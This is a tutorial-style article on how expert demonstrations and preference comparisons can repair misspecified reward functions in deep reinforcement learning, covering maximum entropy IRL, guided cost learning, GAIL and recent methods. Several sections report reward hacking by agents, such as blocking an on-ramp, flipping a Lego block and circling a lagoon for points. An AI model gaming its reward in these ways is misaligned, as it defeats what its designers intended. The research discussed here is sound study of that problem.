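# Correcting a hand-written reward function with expert demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning

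## When is a hand-written reward wrong, and what can demonstrations add?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. For most practical tasks a designer has to write this rule, and the agent optimises what the designer wrote, which can differ a good deal from what the designer meant. One remedy is to record people doing the task well, infer a reward that would explain their choices, and use it to replace or adjust the hand-written one. How much this helps depends on what was wrong with the hand-written reward.

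### Basic terms

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a shop to a customer. Route A takes 4 minutes and crosses a flower bed. Route B takes 6 minutes and goes around it. The designer's reward is −1 per minute.

The robot's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as where it is, which way it faces and whether it still has the parcel. In each state it takes an *action*, such as turning left. A *policy* assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one trip from start to finish, and the sum of the rewards along it is its *return*, which is −4 for route A and −6 for route B. Many designers shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The robot example uses γ = 1, so every minute counts the same. *Features*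 are the measured properties of a situation on which a reward may depend. Here they could include minutes elapsed and flower beds crossed, but the designer has used only the minutes.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an optimisation algorithm finds the network's weights, while people define the objective, choose the data and build the learning algorithm. Designers therefore have to express much of their intention through the reward function. Roy adds that many researchers never face this difficulty because they work on benchmarks that already include a reward.

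An agent trained with a reward of −1 per minute learns to take route A, but experts making the same delivery take route B in 90% of trips.

### When a reward counts as wrong

The *true reward* is the reward that would express what the designer wants, which nobody can write down or observe directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use it to state a formal test. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average under the true reward. Let π_hand be a policy that is optimal for the hand-written reward and π_best one that is optimal for the true reward. The hand-written reward is *misspecified* in a given environment if

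J(π_hand) < J(π_best).

A reward can be incomplete and still pass the test, because the test concerns behaviour. If trampling the flower bed is as bad as one minute of delay, route A is equivalent to 5 minutes and route B to 6, so a robot that ignores flowers still makes the right choice. If the damage is as bad as three minutes, route A is equivalent to 7 minutes and the same reward is misspecified. The environment matters too. If a new shortcut reduces route B to 4.5 minutes, ignoring the flower bed leads to the wrong choice even when the damage is only as bad as one minute.

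The test requires the true reward, so nobody can run it outside a laboratory. Researchers instead write two rewards for a simulated task, train on one, and keep the other back as a stand-in for the true reward.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the given reward but badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if switching between some pair of policies raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that improves the return under the hand-written reward can never reduce it under the true one.

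Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them values all policies equally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost every reward anyone would write is hackable by this definition, so it cannot separate a sensible attempt from a bad one. They instead define a reasonable proxy relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving in the environment. A hand-written reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy earned.

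This definition also explains why bad rewards look fine to the people who write them. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers picture ordinary behaviour and write a reward that tracks the goal within that range. For example, average vehicle speed is a sound measure of traffic flow when cars are driven the way people drive them, but the correlation breaks down when an optimiser drives them in ways no person would.

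### Three kinds of fault

A hand-written reward can leave out something that matters, as with the flower bed. A documented case comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents to set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic, using population data from Austin, Texas. There were five stages of restriction, and each day the agent could raise, lower or keep the current stage. The training reward counted infections and the severity of the restrictions. A separate reward, used only for evaluation, also counted political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions early, before intensive-care units showed any sign of trouble. This policy did very well on the two quantities in the training reward, but it required people to accept a lockdown when no epidemic was visible.

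A hand-written reward can include every relevant consideration but weight them wrongly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. One of their checks calculates how much collision risk a reward allows in exchange for gains in its other terms, then compares that with the risk people accept. Most of the rewards they tested failed this check. These rewards were published in respected venues, which makes the finding more telling than a fault that an experimenter plants on purpose, but the check examines only the reward and doesn't establish how a trained car would behave. Pan and colleagues tested behaviour in a traffic simulation and found that the true reward fell when they penalised lane changes too lightly.

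A hand-written reward can be wrong because the agent can increase the measured quantity without achieving the outcome it stands for. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned it by flipping the block over, which raised that face without stacking anything. Changing the reward's weight would not have helped, because the agent could still have raised the face without stacking the block.

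In practice, these kinds of error overlap. Driving illustrates why designers make all of them at once. Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should trade off progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car, and the right weights probably differ between regions and manufacturers.

### More capable agents do worse

The epidemic and traffic results come from a larger experiment by Pan and colleagues. They wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulations (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid) and paired each with a true reward that the agents were not trained on. They then trained agents of varying capability on each misspecified reward, mostly by changing the size of the neural networks, over two to four orders of magnitude in parameter count. As a check, they also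 varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five it fell abruptly, at a "phase transition" where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is a motorway on-ramp, where the goal was a short average commute but the training reward was average velocity. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled into traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger ones kept their own cars stopped on the ramp. Average velocity rose because the vehicles on the main road far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

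The training reward and the true reward were positively correlated, often strongly, in most of the settings where hacking occurred, so a spot check on typical behaviour would have given little warning. In Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no measurable harm, but longer training lowered the true reward after an early period in which the two rewards had moved together.

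The researchers chose the nine cases, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often hand-written rewards fail in general. One of the five, the insulin task, is also debatable. Its training reward was the patient's health risk and its "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who cannot afford much insulin, and many readers would say the training reward was the better goal. The on-ramp case doesn't have this problem. It supports a conclusion that Krakovna and colleagues had drawn from about 60 anecdotes, that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a strong one finds. A reward that worked with one optimiser can therefore fail with a better one. The experiments date from 2022 and used small networks in simulators, but later researchers, including Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, have kept using the same environments to test ways of repairing rewards.

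### How designers actually write rewards

Errors in hand-written rewards may be more than a minor nuisance, because even experts often design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had arrived at their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had written one, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the reward by trial and error.

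They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward function for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of the failures appeared only when food and water were in opposite corners. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid.

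The main cause was that participants misunderstood how an agent uses rewards. About 83% ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. One participant gave −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1.0 for neither. With these rewards, an agent that is hungry beside the water receives 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty too and receiving −1.0. The optimal policy is therefore to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants ever mentioned how rewards accumulate.

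Trial and error also led many participants to tune their reward to the learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded another that worked markedly better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

The study was limited to one toy task and a one-hour session, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. But a toy task with four numbers ought to be the easy case. The participants knew what good behaviour looked like, and presumably all of them could have steered the agent to the water and then to the food by hand, but they could not turn that knowledge into numbers.

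### What a demonstration adds

Demonstrations can help fill that gap. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions of someone doing the task, and it can help correct a reward by showing what the person gave up. The experts who take route B spend two extra minutes on each trip. A reward of −1 per minute gives them no reason to do that, so their trips are evidence that they also care about something else, which they usually treat as worth more than two minutes. The designer forgot to include it in the reward, and the experts may never have put it into words.

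OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers suggested that an agent that learned from recordings of people would have tried to finish, since nearly all human players do, but they did not test this in that work.

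Demonstrations do not show why experts act as they do, or how to score behavior that experts never try. The recordings of route B do not establish that experts are avoiding the flower bed, since they might be avoiding mud or a dog. The recordings also do not show why experts took route A on 10% of trips, which could reflect hurry, carelessness or a different view of flowers. Where the agent can manipulate a measurement by flipping a block, recordings of people stacking blocks contain no flipped block with a low score, because the people do not flip blocks.

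There are two ways to use such recordings. The simpler is imitation, or cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state and then lets it act on those predictions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the experts' behaviour, then trains an agent on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most deep versions build on maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward.

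A cloned policy and a learned reward can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose roadworks turn route B into a 40-minute detour. A cloned policy has learned that the robot turns towards B at the corner, and will probably keep turning. A reward that treats crossing the flower bed as equivalent to a few minutes' delay would sensibly favour crossing it this once. IRL has a second advantage where the designer already has a reward. Its output is also a reward, so the two can be compared, added or traded off, whereas copied actions give the designer no reward term to add. But an agent will now optimise the learned reward, with the same pressure that made the hand-written one fail. Skalse and colleagues think that rewards from IRL may be better used to help train a policy than as specifications to optimise, though they concede that their strict definition makes this conclusion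 stronger than it perhaps should be.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate. A person cannot easily control a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape, but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on that reward, and the agent's new behaviour supplied the next clips.

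To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total learned reward of two clips or trajectories. The probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If two clips have equal total rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better,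 and the formula alone treats such mistakes as nearly impossible.

The delivery robot's hand-written reward is R = −4 for route A and R = −6 for route B, so the formula predicts that a person shown both trips would prefer B about 12% of the time. If people repeatedly preferred B, the learned reward for A would fall until the prediction matched their answers.

When people made the comparisons, the method needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time per task, with a typical comparison taking 3 to 5 seconds. It taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward to write. Demonstrations cover the situations that experts get into, while comparisons can cover anything the agent has just done, such as circling a lagoon.

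## How is a reward function computed from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a numerical reward from the experts' preference for route B. Nearly every method takes a candidate reward, works out how an agent would behave under it, and changes the reward wherever that behaviour differs from the experts'. Working out the agent's behaviour takes the most computation, and many researchers have looked for ways to reduce it.

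### Early methods: do at least as well as the expert

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the expert's policy is optimal, so the reward function must be one under which no other policy earns more. Many reward functions meet this requirement, including one that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that separates the expert's policy from worse ones by as much as possible. They formulated this as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

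*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's average return then depends only on its *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature over a trip. For example, route A takes 4 minutes and crosses 1 flower bed, while route B takes 6 minutes and crosses none. The experts take route A on 10% of trips and route B on the rest, so they average 5.8 minutes and 0.1 flower beds. An agent that matches both averages earns the same average return as the experts under any weights, including the unknown true ones.

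Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights, within a fixed overall size, under which the experts beat every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this procedure ends with a policy, or a mixture of policies, that performs nearly as well as the expert. They also warned that it does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, and the result can be far off, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose the starting policy is route A. The experts average 1.8 more minutes than route A and 0.9 fewer flower beds, so the weights with the largest margin are about +0.89 per minute and −0.45 per flower bed. Route B scores highest under those weights, and the algorithm stops, because taking B in 90% of trips and A in the rest matches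 the experts' averages exactly. The behaviour is right, but the weights reward the robot for being slow. If roadworks stretched route B to 40 minutes, an agent trained on this reward would prefer it even more strongly. This hardly matters for copying the experts on today's streets, but it is a serious defect if the goal is to repair a reward.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Real experts are also inconsistent. No reward makes both routes strictly best, and a reward that makes them tie gives no reason for the experts to choose B nine times as often as A. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by modelling the probability of each trajectory. Many probability distributions over routes can have the same average features as the experts. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what matching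 those averages requires. When actions have predictable outcomes, this distribution has the form

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

Here R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is a normalising sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons.

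Some earlier models applied an exponential rule to each action separately, which can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three such routes, two of which share their first turn. The action-by-action model gives a probability of one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route one third.

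Fitting the model means finding the reward that makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The log-probability of one demonstration is R(τ) − log Z. Let θ be the weights on the features. When θ changes, R(τ) changes by the feature totals of the demonstration, and log Z changes by the average feature totals of the trajectories that the model predicts. Averaged over all demonstrations, the gradient of the log-likelihood L is therefore

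∇L = (experts' average features) − (model's average features).

The model's average features equal Σ D(s)f(s), where D(s) is the number of times the model is expected to visit state s and f(s) is that state's features. If the model's trips cross flower beds more often than the experts' do, the update lowers the weight on flower beds. Training stops when the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. If outcomes are predictable and the reward is a weighted sum, L has no inferior local peaks where the search could get stuck. If outcomes are random, the exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on people's choices.

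### Fitting the flower-bed penalty

The corrected reward function keeps the designer's −1 per minute and adds an unknown penalty w for crossing the flower bed. Path A takes four minutes and crosses the bed, so its total reward is R(A) = −4 − w. The total for path B, which avoids the bed but takes six minutes, is R(B) = −6.

The hand-written reward corresponds to w = 0, and under it the model predicts that 88% of trips take route A. The experts take it in 10%. The gradient for w is the difference between these shares, 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78. A step of that size raises w to 0.78 and lowers the predicted share of route A to 77%. The next step brings w to 1.45 and the share to 63%. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and the updates settle where the predicted odds for route B equal the experts' odds of 9 to 1:

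R(B) − R(A) = −2 + w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so w ≈ 4.2.

The fitted reward penalizes crossing the flower bed as much as 4.2 minutes of delay. This figure depends on keeping the weight on minutes fixed, since many pairs of weights would produce the same odds.

The penalty w also depends on how consistent the experts are. If they took route B in 99% of trips, w would be 6.6, and if they split evenly it would be 2. If every recorded trip took route B, which could easily happen with ten recordings, no finite w would fit, because a larger w would always make the recordings slightly more probable. Researchers therefore usually add a term that discourages large weights, and w then depends partly on the strength of that term. Because the model treats consistency as strength of preference, an expert who always takes route B out of habit produces the same penalty as one who would accept an hour's delay to spare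 the flowers.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy method on GPS records from 25 taxis in Pittsburgh. Their reward had 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The learned reward matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route, which is roughly what a reward of −1 per minute would do. The share of trips in which the prediction covered at least 90% of the route rose from 43.1% to 53.0%. The best rival method that also learned from the drivers matched 77.7% of the distance, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the weights, and the maximum entropy model added about one percentage point. The test measured only how well the method predicted routes, since nobody knows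 the drivers' true reward.

### Why each update is expensive

With two routes, we can calculate the model's average features in one line of arithmetic. In a city, the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the road network twice in each training iteration.

1. Compute the reward of every state from the current weights.
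2. Work backwards from the destination. At each junction, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. The share belonging to each turn is the probability that the model takes it.
3. Work forwards from the start, passing these probabilities along the roads, to get the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Subtract the model's average features from the experts' and adjust the weights.

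Step 2 is a reinforcement learning problem, because it finds good behaviour for the current reward. It has to run again after every adjustment to the reward, since a different flower-bed penalty can change the best turn even at junctions far from any flower bed. Ziebart and colleagues had a complete map of about 300,000 road segments and knew exactly where each turn led, but they still considered only a smaller set of reasonably good paths to save time.

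No such map exists for a robot arm, because its joint angles vary continuously and nobody knows in advance exactly how objects will slide or tip. Step 2 then requires fully training a deep reinforcement learning agent, so a method that adjusts the reward 500 times would need 500 training runs.

### Neural networks as rewards

A weighted sum also limits what the reward can represent. It can penalise flower beds and penalise speed, but it cannot make speed matter only beside a flower bed unless the designer adds that combination as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in a state's features and outputs its reward. The gradient is

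∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_expert(s) − μ_model(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ, summed over states s,

where θ now stands for the network's weights, r(s) is the reward it gives to state s, and μ is the average number of visits to that state. The first factor is the same difference between expert and model as before. The second comes from backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how each weight in a network affects its output.

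For a map cell in the flower bed, the first factor starts at 0.10 − 0.88 = −0.78. Backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to lower that cell's reward. Cells with similar inputs share these weights, so their rewards tend to fall too. The network can therefore penalise a flower bed that no expert has ever passed, but it will also penalise harmless ground that looks similar.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on small simulated benchmarks in which 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. It did about as well as the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and better than them on a new one whose true reward depended on complicated combinations of features. With wider convolutional layers, which process a cell together with its neighbours, the network could also work from raw inputs. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) later scaled the method up to more than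 25,000 recorded driving trajectories. Both versions still require a lot of computation because each iteration solves the whole planning problem for the current reward.

### Estimating the normalising sum by sampling

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed the need for a map and for a complete solution at every iteration. They work with a cost c, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and minimise

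L(θ) = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z.

The average cost falls when the network makes the demonstrations cheaper, while log Z falls when it makes other trajectories more expensive. Since Z adds up every possible trajectory, they estimate it from M trajectories τ₁ to τ_M, drawn from a distribution q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. If route A appears ten times as often as its cost alone would justify, each appearance counts a tenth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, requires no model of the physics because the robot can generate the samples by moving.

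The choice of q makes a large difference in practice. A robot that moves at random will almost never reach the customer, so its samples will miss the low-cost trajectories that make up most of Z. The ideal sampler would draw each trajectory in proportion to exp(−c). A policy trained to convergence on the current cost, with a bonus for randomness, does this. Finn and colleagues therefore use the policy as the sampler. They run it on the robot, add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones, update the cost network with this pool and then improve the policy by a limited step. Guided cost learning updates the reward during a single training run, whereas older methods trained a complete policy after each change in the reward.

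When Finn and colleagues used small batches, they had to add demonstrations to the sampled trajectories, because otherwise the loss often fell without limit. This probably happened because, when no sample resembles a demonstration, the network can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without raising its estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues also show that leaving out the division by q, as some earlier researchers had suggested, makes the estimate inconsistent and fails to recover good costs.

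The method worked both in simulation and on physical robots. In one task, a PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, without hand-designed features. This was a large advance on toy grids for 2016, but the result measures how well the robot performed the task, not whether the cost network would output sensible costs in a different kitchen.

### Training a discriminator against the policy

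In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why an imitator should learn a reward at all. They analysed what happens when maximum entropy IRL produces a reward and ordinary reinforcement learning then optimises it. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, with no extra term to constrain it, the resulting agent visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Rewards can therefore be seen as values that are adjusted until the agent's visits match the expert's. The penalty of 4.2 is one such value, since it makes the model cross the flower bed in 10% of trips.

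An algorithm can try to match the expert's visits directly, but exact matching fails with limited recordings because the agent would have to avoid every situation that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a softer comparison. A neural network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent receives reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. The two networks train in alternation, so GAIL never has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward. In high-dimensional simulated physics tasks, GAIL imitated experts much better than the other methods Ho and Ermon tested.

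The discriminator's output changes meaning during training, even though it looks like a learned reward. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a visit came from the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, gives −log D as one version of the reward. Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking route A in 88% of trips. The best possible estimate for the flower bed is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.10), or about 0.90, which gives a reward of 0.11. A cell on route B has D ≈ 0.12 and a reward of about 2.1, so the robot shifts towards route B.

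Once the agent takes route B in 90% of trips, it visits every cell as often as the experts do, so the discriminator's best estimate is 0.5 for every cell. Each cell, including the flower bed, then gives a reward of −log 0.5 = 0.69. A new agent trained on this final discriminator would have no reason to go around the flowers. It would also receive 0.69 for every extra step, so it would get the most reward by never reaching its destination.

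Training rarely reaches a perfect balance, so the discriminator usually scores some cells differently from others. These differences reflect where the last policy still departed from the experts. If the robot had already learned to avoid the flower bed, the scores would contain little information about the penalty.

### Which methods give a reusable reward?

To correct a hand-written reward, a designer needs a learned reward that still works without the policy that helped produce it. Maximum entropy IRL produces one. For example, with w = 4.2, route A totals −8.2, so the robot crosses the flower bed during the 40-minute roadworks but goes around it whenever route B takes less than 8.2 minutes. The deep version also produces a reusable reward, a network that a designer can apply to a new map with the same kinds of input.

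Guided cost learning returns a cost network and a policy. The cost network calls for more caution because it was trained on demonstrations and the policy's own trajectories, so its values elsewhere are extrapolations. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that a few demonstrations may not be enough to learn a cost that works everywhere in a complex task. In that case, they suggest keeping the policy, which amounts to imitation.

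GAIL does not give a reusable reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, discusses GAIL alongside IRL methods but says it is not fully one of them, because it does not recover the reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which builds on GAIL, accepts that its rewards might not correspond to a true one and uses them only to match the expert's state-action visits. A variant, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular structure so that a reward can be extracted from it. A designer who finds "a reward learned with a discriminator" in a robotics paper should check whether the method is GAIL or AIRL.

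### Lower costs and steadier training since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce both the number of demonstrations and the amount of computation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing the number of demonstrations. A reward is more likely to transfer to new conditions if experts have performed the task under several different ones, but each recording takes expert time. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses each further environment to reduce the remaining uncertainty. For the delivery robot, this would mean choosing which street to close before recording the next trips. The paper reports that the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments, and it proves a bound on the number required. The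 bound's rate does not depend on how many environments are available.

Alternating between reward and policy updates can also make training unstable, because each network learns from the other while the other keeps changing. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes both the instability and the heavy computation to this nested structure, especially when states and actions are continuous or have many dimensions. It adapts the idea of a trust region to limit how much one update may change the reward.

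In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) set out to infer an opponent's goals while the opponent is still acting, when there is no time to collect a large batch of recordings. The log Z term in guided cost learning makes it difficult to update from one observation at a time, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. They replace the loss with one that does split, and prove that it is an upper bound on the original as long as costs and sampling probabilities stay within fixed limits. Their method then updates the reward after each new observation, using both the slope and curvature of the loss. It converged faster than competing methods in simulated benchmarks. However, minimizing the upper bound may not minimize the original loss, and the method still needs a policy to generate samples.

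Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop altogether. They begin with a diffusion policy, a network that imitates experts by starting with random noise and refining it into an action. In the process, the network learns which way to nudge a slightly wrong action to make it more like an expert's. Under the maximum entropy model, an expert's action becomes more probable as its long-term value Q rises. If the model starts with no preference among actions, then

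∇ log π(a|s) = (1/ε) ∇ Q(s, a),

where both gradients are with respect to the action a, π is the expert's policy, and ε sets how random the expert is. The direction that makes a steering angle more typical of experts is therefore also the direction that increases its value.

Chen and colleagues train a second network whose slopes match these directions. Slopes give the relative value of actions within one state but say nothing about whether one state is better than another, so a further stage estimates an offset for each state. The reward then follows by subtraction:

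r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected value of the next state).

Each network trains once on a fixed set of recordings, and no agent has to practise the task. On four benchmarks, including a simulated kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen, the method was two to three times as fast as the quickest alternatives in most settings, and it recovered rewards at least as well as the leading methods.

The speed depends on the expert behaving as the maximum entropy model assumes and on the diffusion policy learning the right directions. The actions also have to vary continuously, as a steering angle does, because a discrete choice, such as one between two routes, has no gradient. The loop that Chen and colleagues remove also helps correct mistakes in the reward. If a half-finished reward has no penalty for a patch of flowers, an agent that discovers this during training visits the patch far more often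 than the experts do, and the next update lowers the reward there. If no agent tries out the reward during training, such a mistake can remain until someone optimises the finished reward.

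## How can demonstrations correct an existing reward without replacing it?

The fit kept the designer's −1 per minute unchanged and added one learned number, the flower-bed penalty of 4.2. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods instead start with no reward and infer everything from the recordings, including what the designer already knew. This discards useful information, because a hand-written reward gives a value for every situation, even ones the experts never enter, while recordings mostly provide evidence about places near the experts' own paths.

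There are four ways to keep the hand-written reward:

- start a reward network from it, then fine-tune the network on demonstrations;
- hold it fixed and learn a correction term to add to it;
- hold it fixed and learn only which states or actions are forbidden;
- hold it fixed, keep an estimate of what is missing, and update that estimate whenever the agent's behaviour surprises a person.

They differ mainly in how much of the designer's work the demonstrations can overturn.

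### Fine-tuning from the hand-written reward

Deep maximum entropy IRL provides no training signal for a map cell that neither the experts nor the model visits, so that cell's reward is whatever the network happens to output. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, used a hand-written cost function to fill this gap. Their training has two stages:

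1. Train the network to reproduce the hand-written cost at every cell. A program computes this cost from laser scans, so nobody has to label anything, and every cell provides a training signal.
2. Continue training the same network on the demonstrations with the ordinary maximum entropy gradient.

The second stage's objective does not include the hand-written cost, which affects the result only through the network's starting weights. The demonstrations can therefore overwrite any part of it. Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped the second stage early to help the network generalise, which probably also preserved more of the hand-written cost.

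The demonstrations were about 25,000 short trajectories from 13 drivers, taken from the dataset behind *Watch This*. Wulfmeier and colleagues collected that dataset over a year by having people drive a modified golf cart along the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. The hand-written cost function marked a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it covered too great a range of heights, then enlarged each obstacle to allow for the size of the vehicle. This rule can wrongly reject a drivable slope, or an underpass where the laser hits both the floor and the ceiling. It can also wrongly accept a flight of stairs if the steps stay below the height threshold.

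| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from drivers' paths |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| IRL from random weights | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| IRL started from the hand-written cost | 46.8 | 0.182 |

The first column measures how improbable the drivers' trajectories are under each cost function, and the second measures how far paths sampled from the model lie from the drivers' own. Lower is better in both. Most of the gain in likelihood comes from the demonstrations. Starting from the hand-written cost improved the first measure by only another 0.8, but it reduced the distance by a further 17%. Both measures somewhat favor the learned costs, because only those were trained to make the drivers' trajectories probable.

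A cost function must also distinguish safe ground from unsafe ground. Wulfmeier and colleagues mixed real trajectories with artificial collision trajectories and checked which ones each cost function classified as drivable. *Precision* is the share of trajectories classified as drivable that are drivable, and *recall* is the share of drivable trajectories that are classified as drivable. The hand-written cost had very high precision but low recall, so a vehicle using it would seldom hit anything but would often get stuck. IRL from random weights found many more of the drivable paths but accepted more collisions. Starting IRL from the hand-written cost instead recovered most of the lost precision and kept recall far above that of the original cost.

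In the example scenes, the fine-tuned network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, correcting the designer's rule where it was too strict and where it was too lenient. The evidence is limited to a handful of chosen scenes, and the experiment included no test drives.

Both learned cost functions also introduce an error in these maps, showing extra obstacles beyond about 13 metres, where the demonstration trajectories end. Past that distance, the model's planner visited cells that the drivers never reached, and training raised the cost of those cells as if the drivers had avoided them. The short recordings therefore caused the network to override a sensible hand-written cost.

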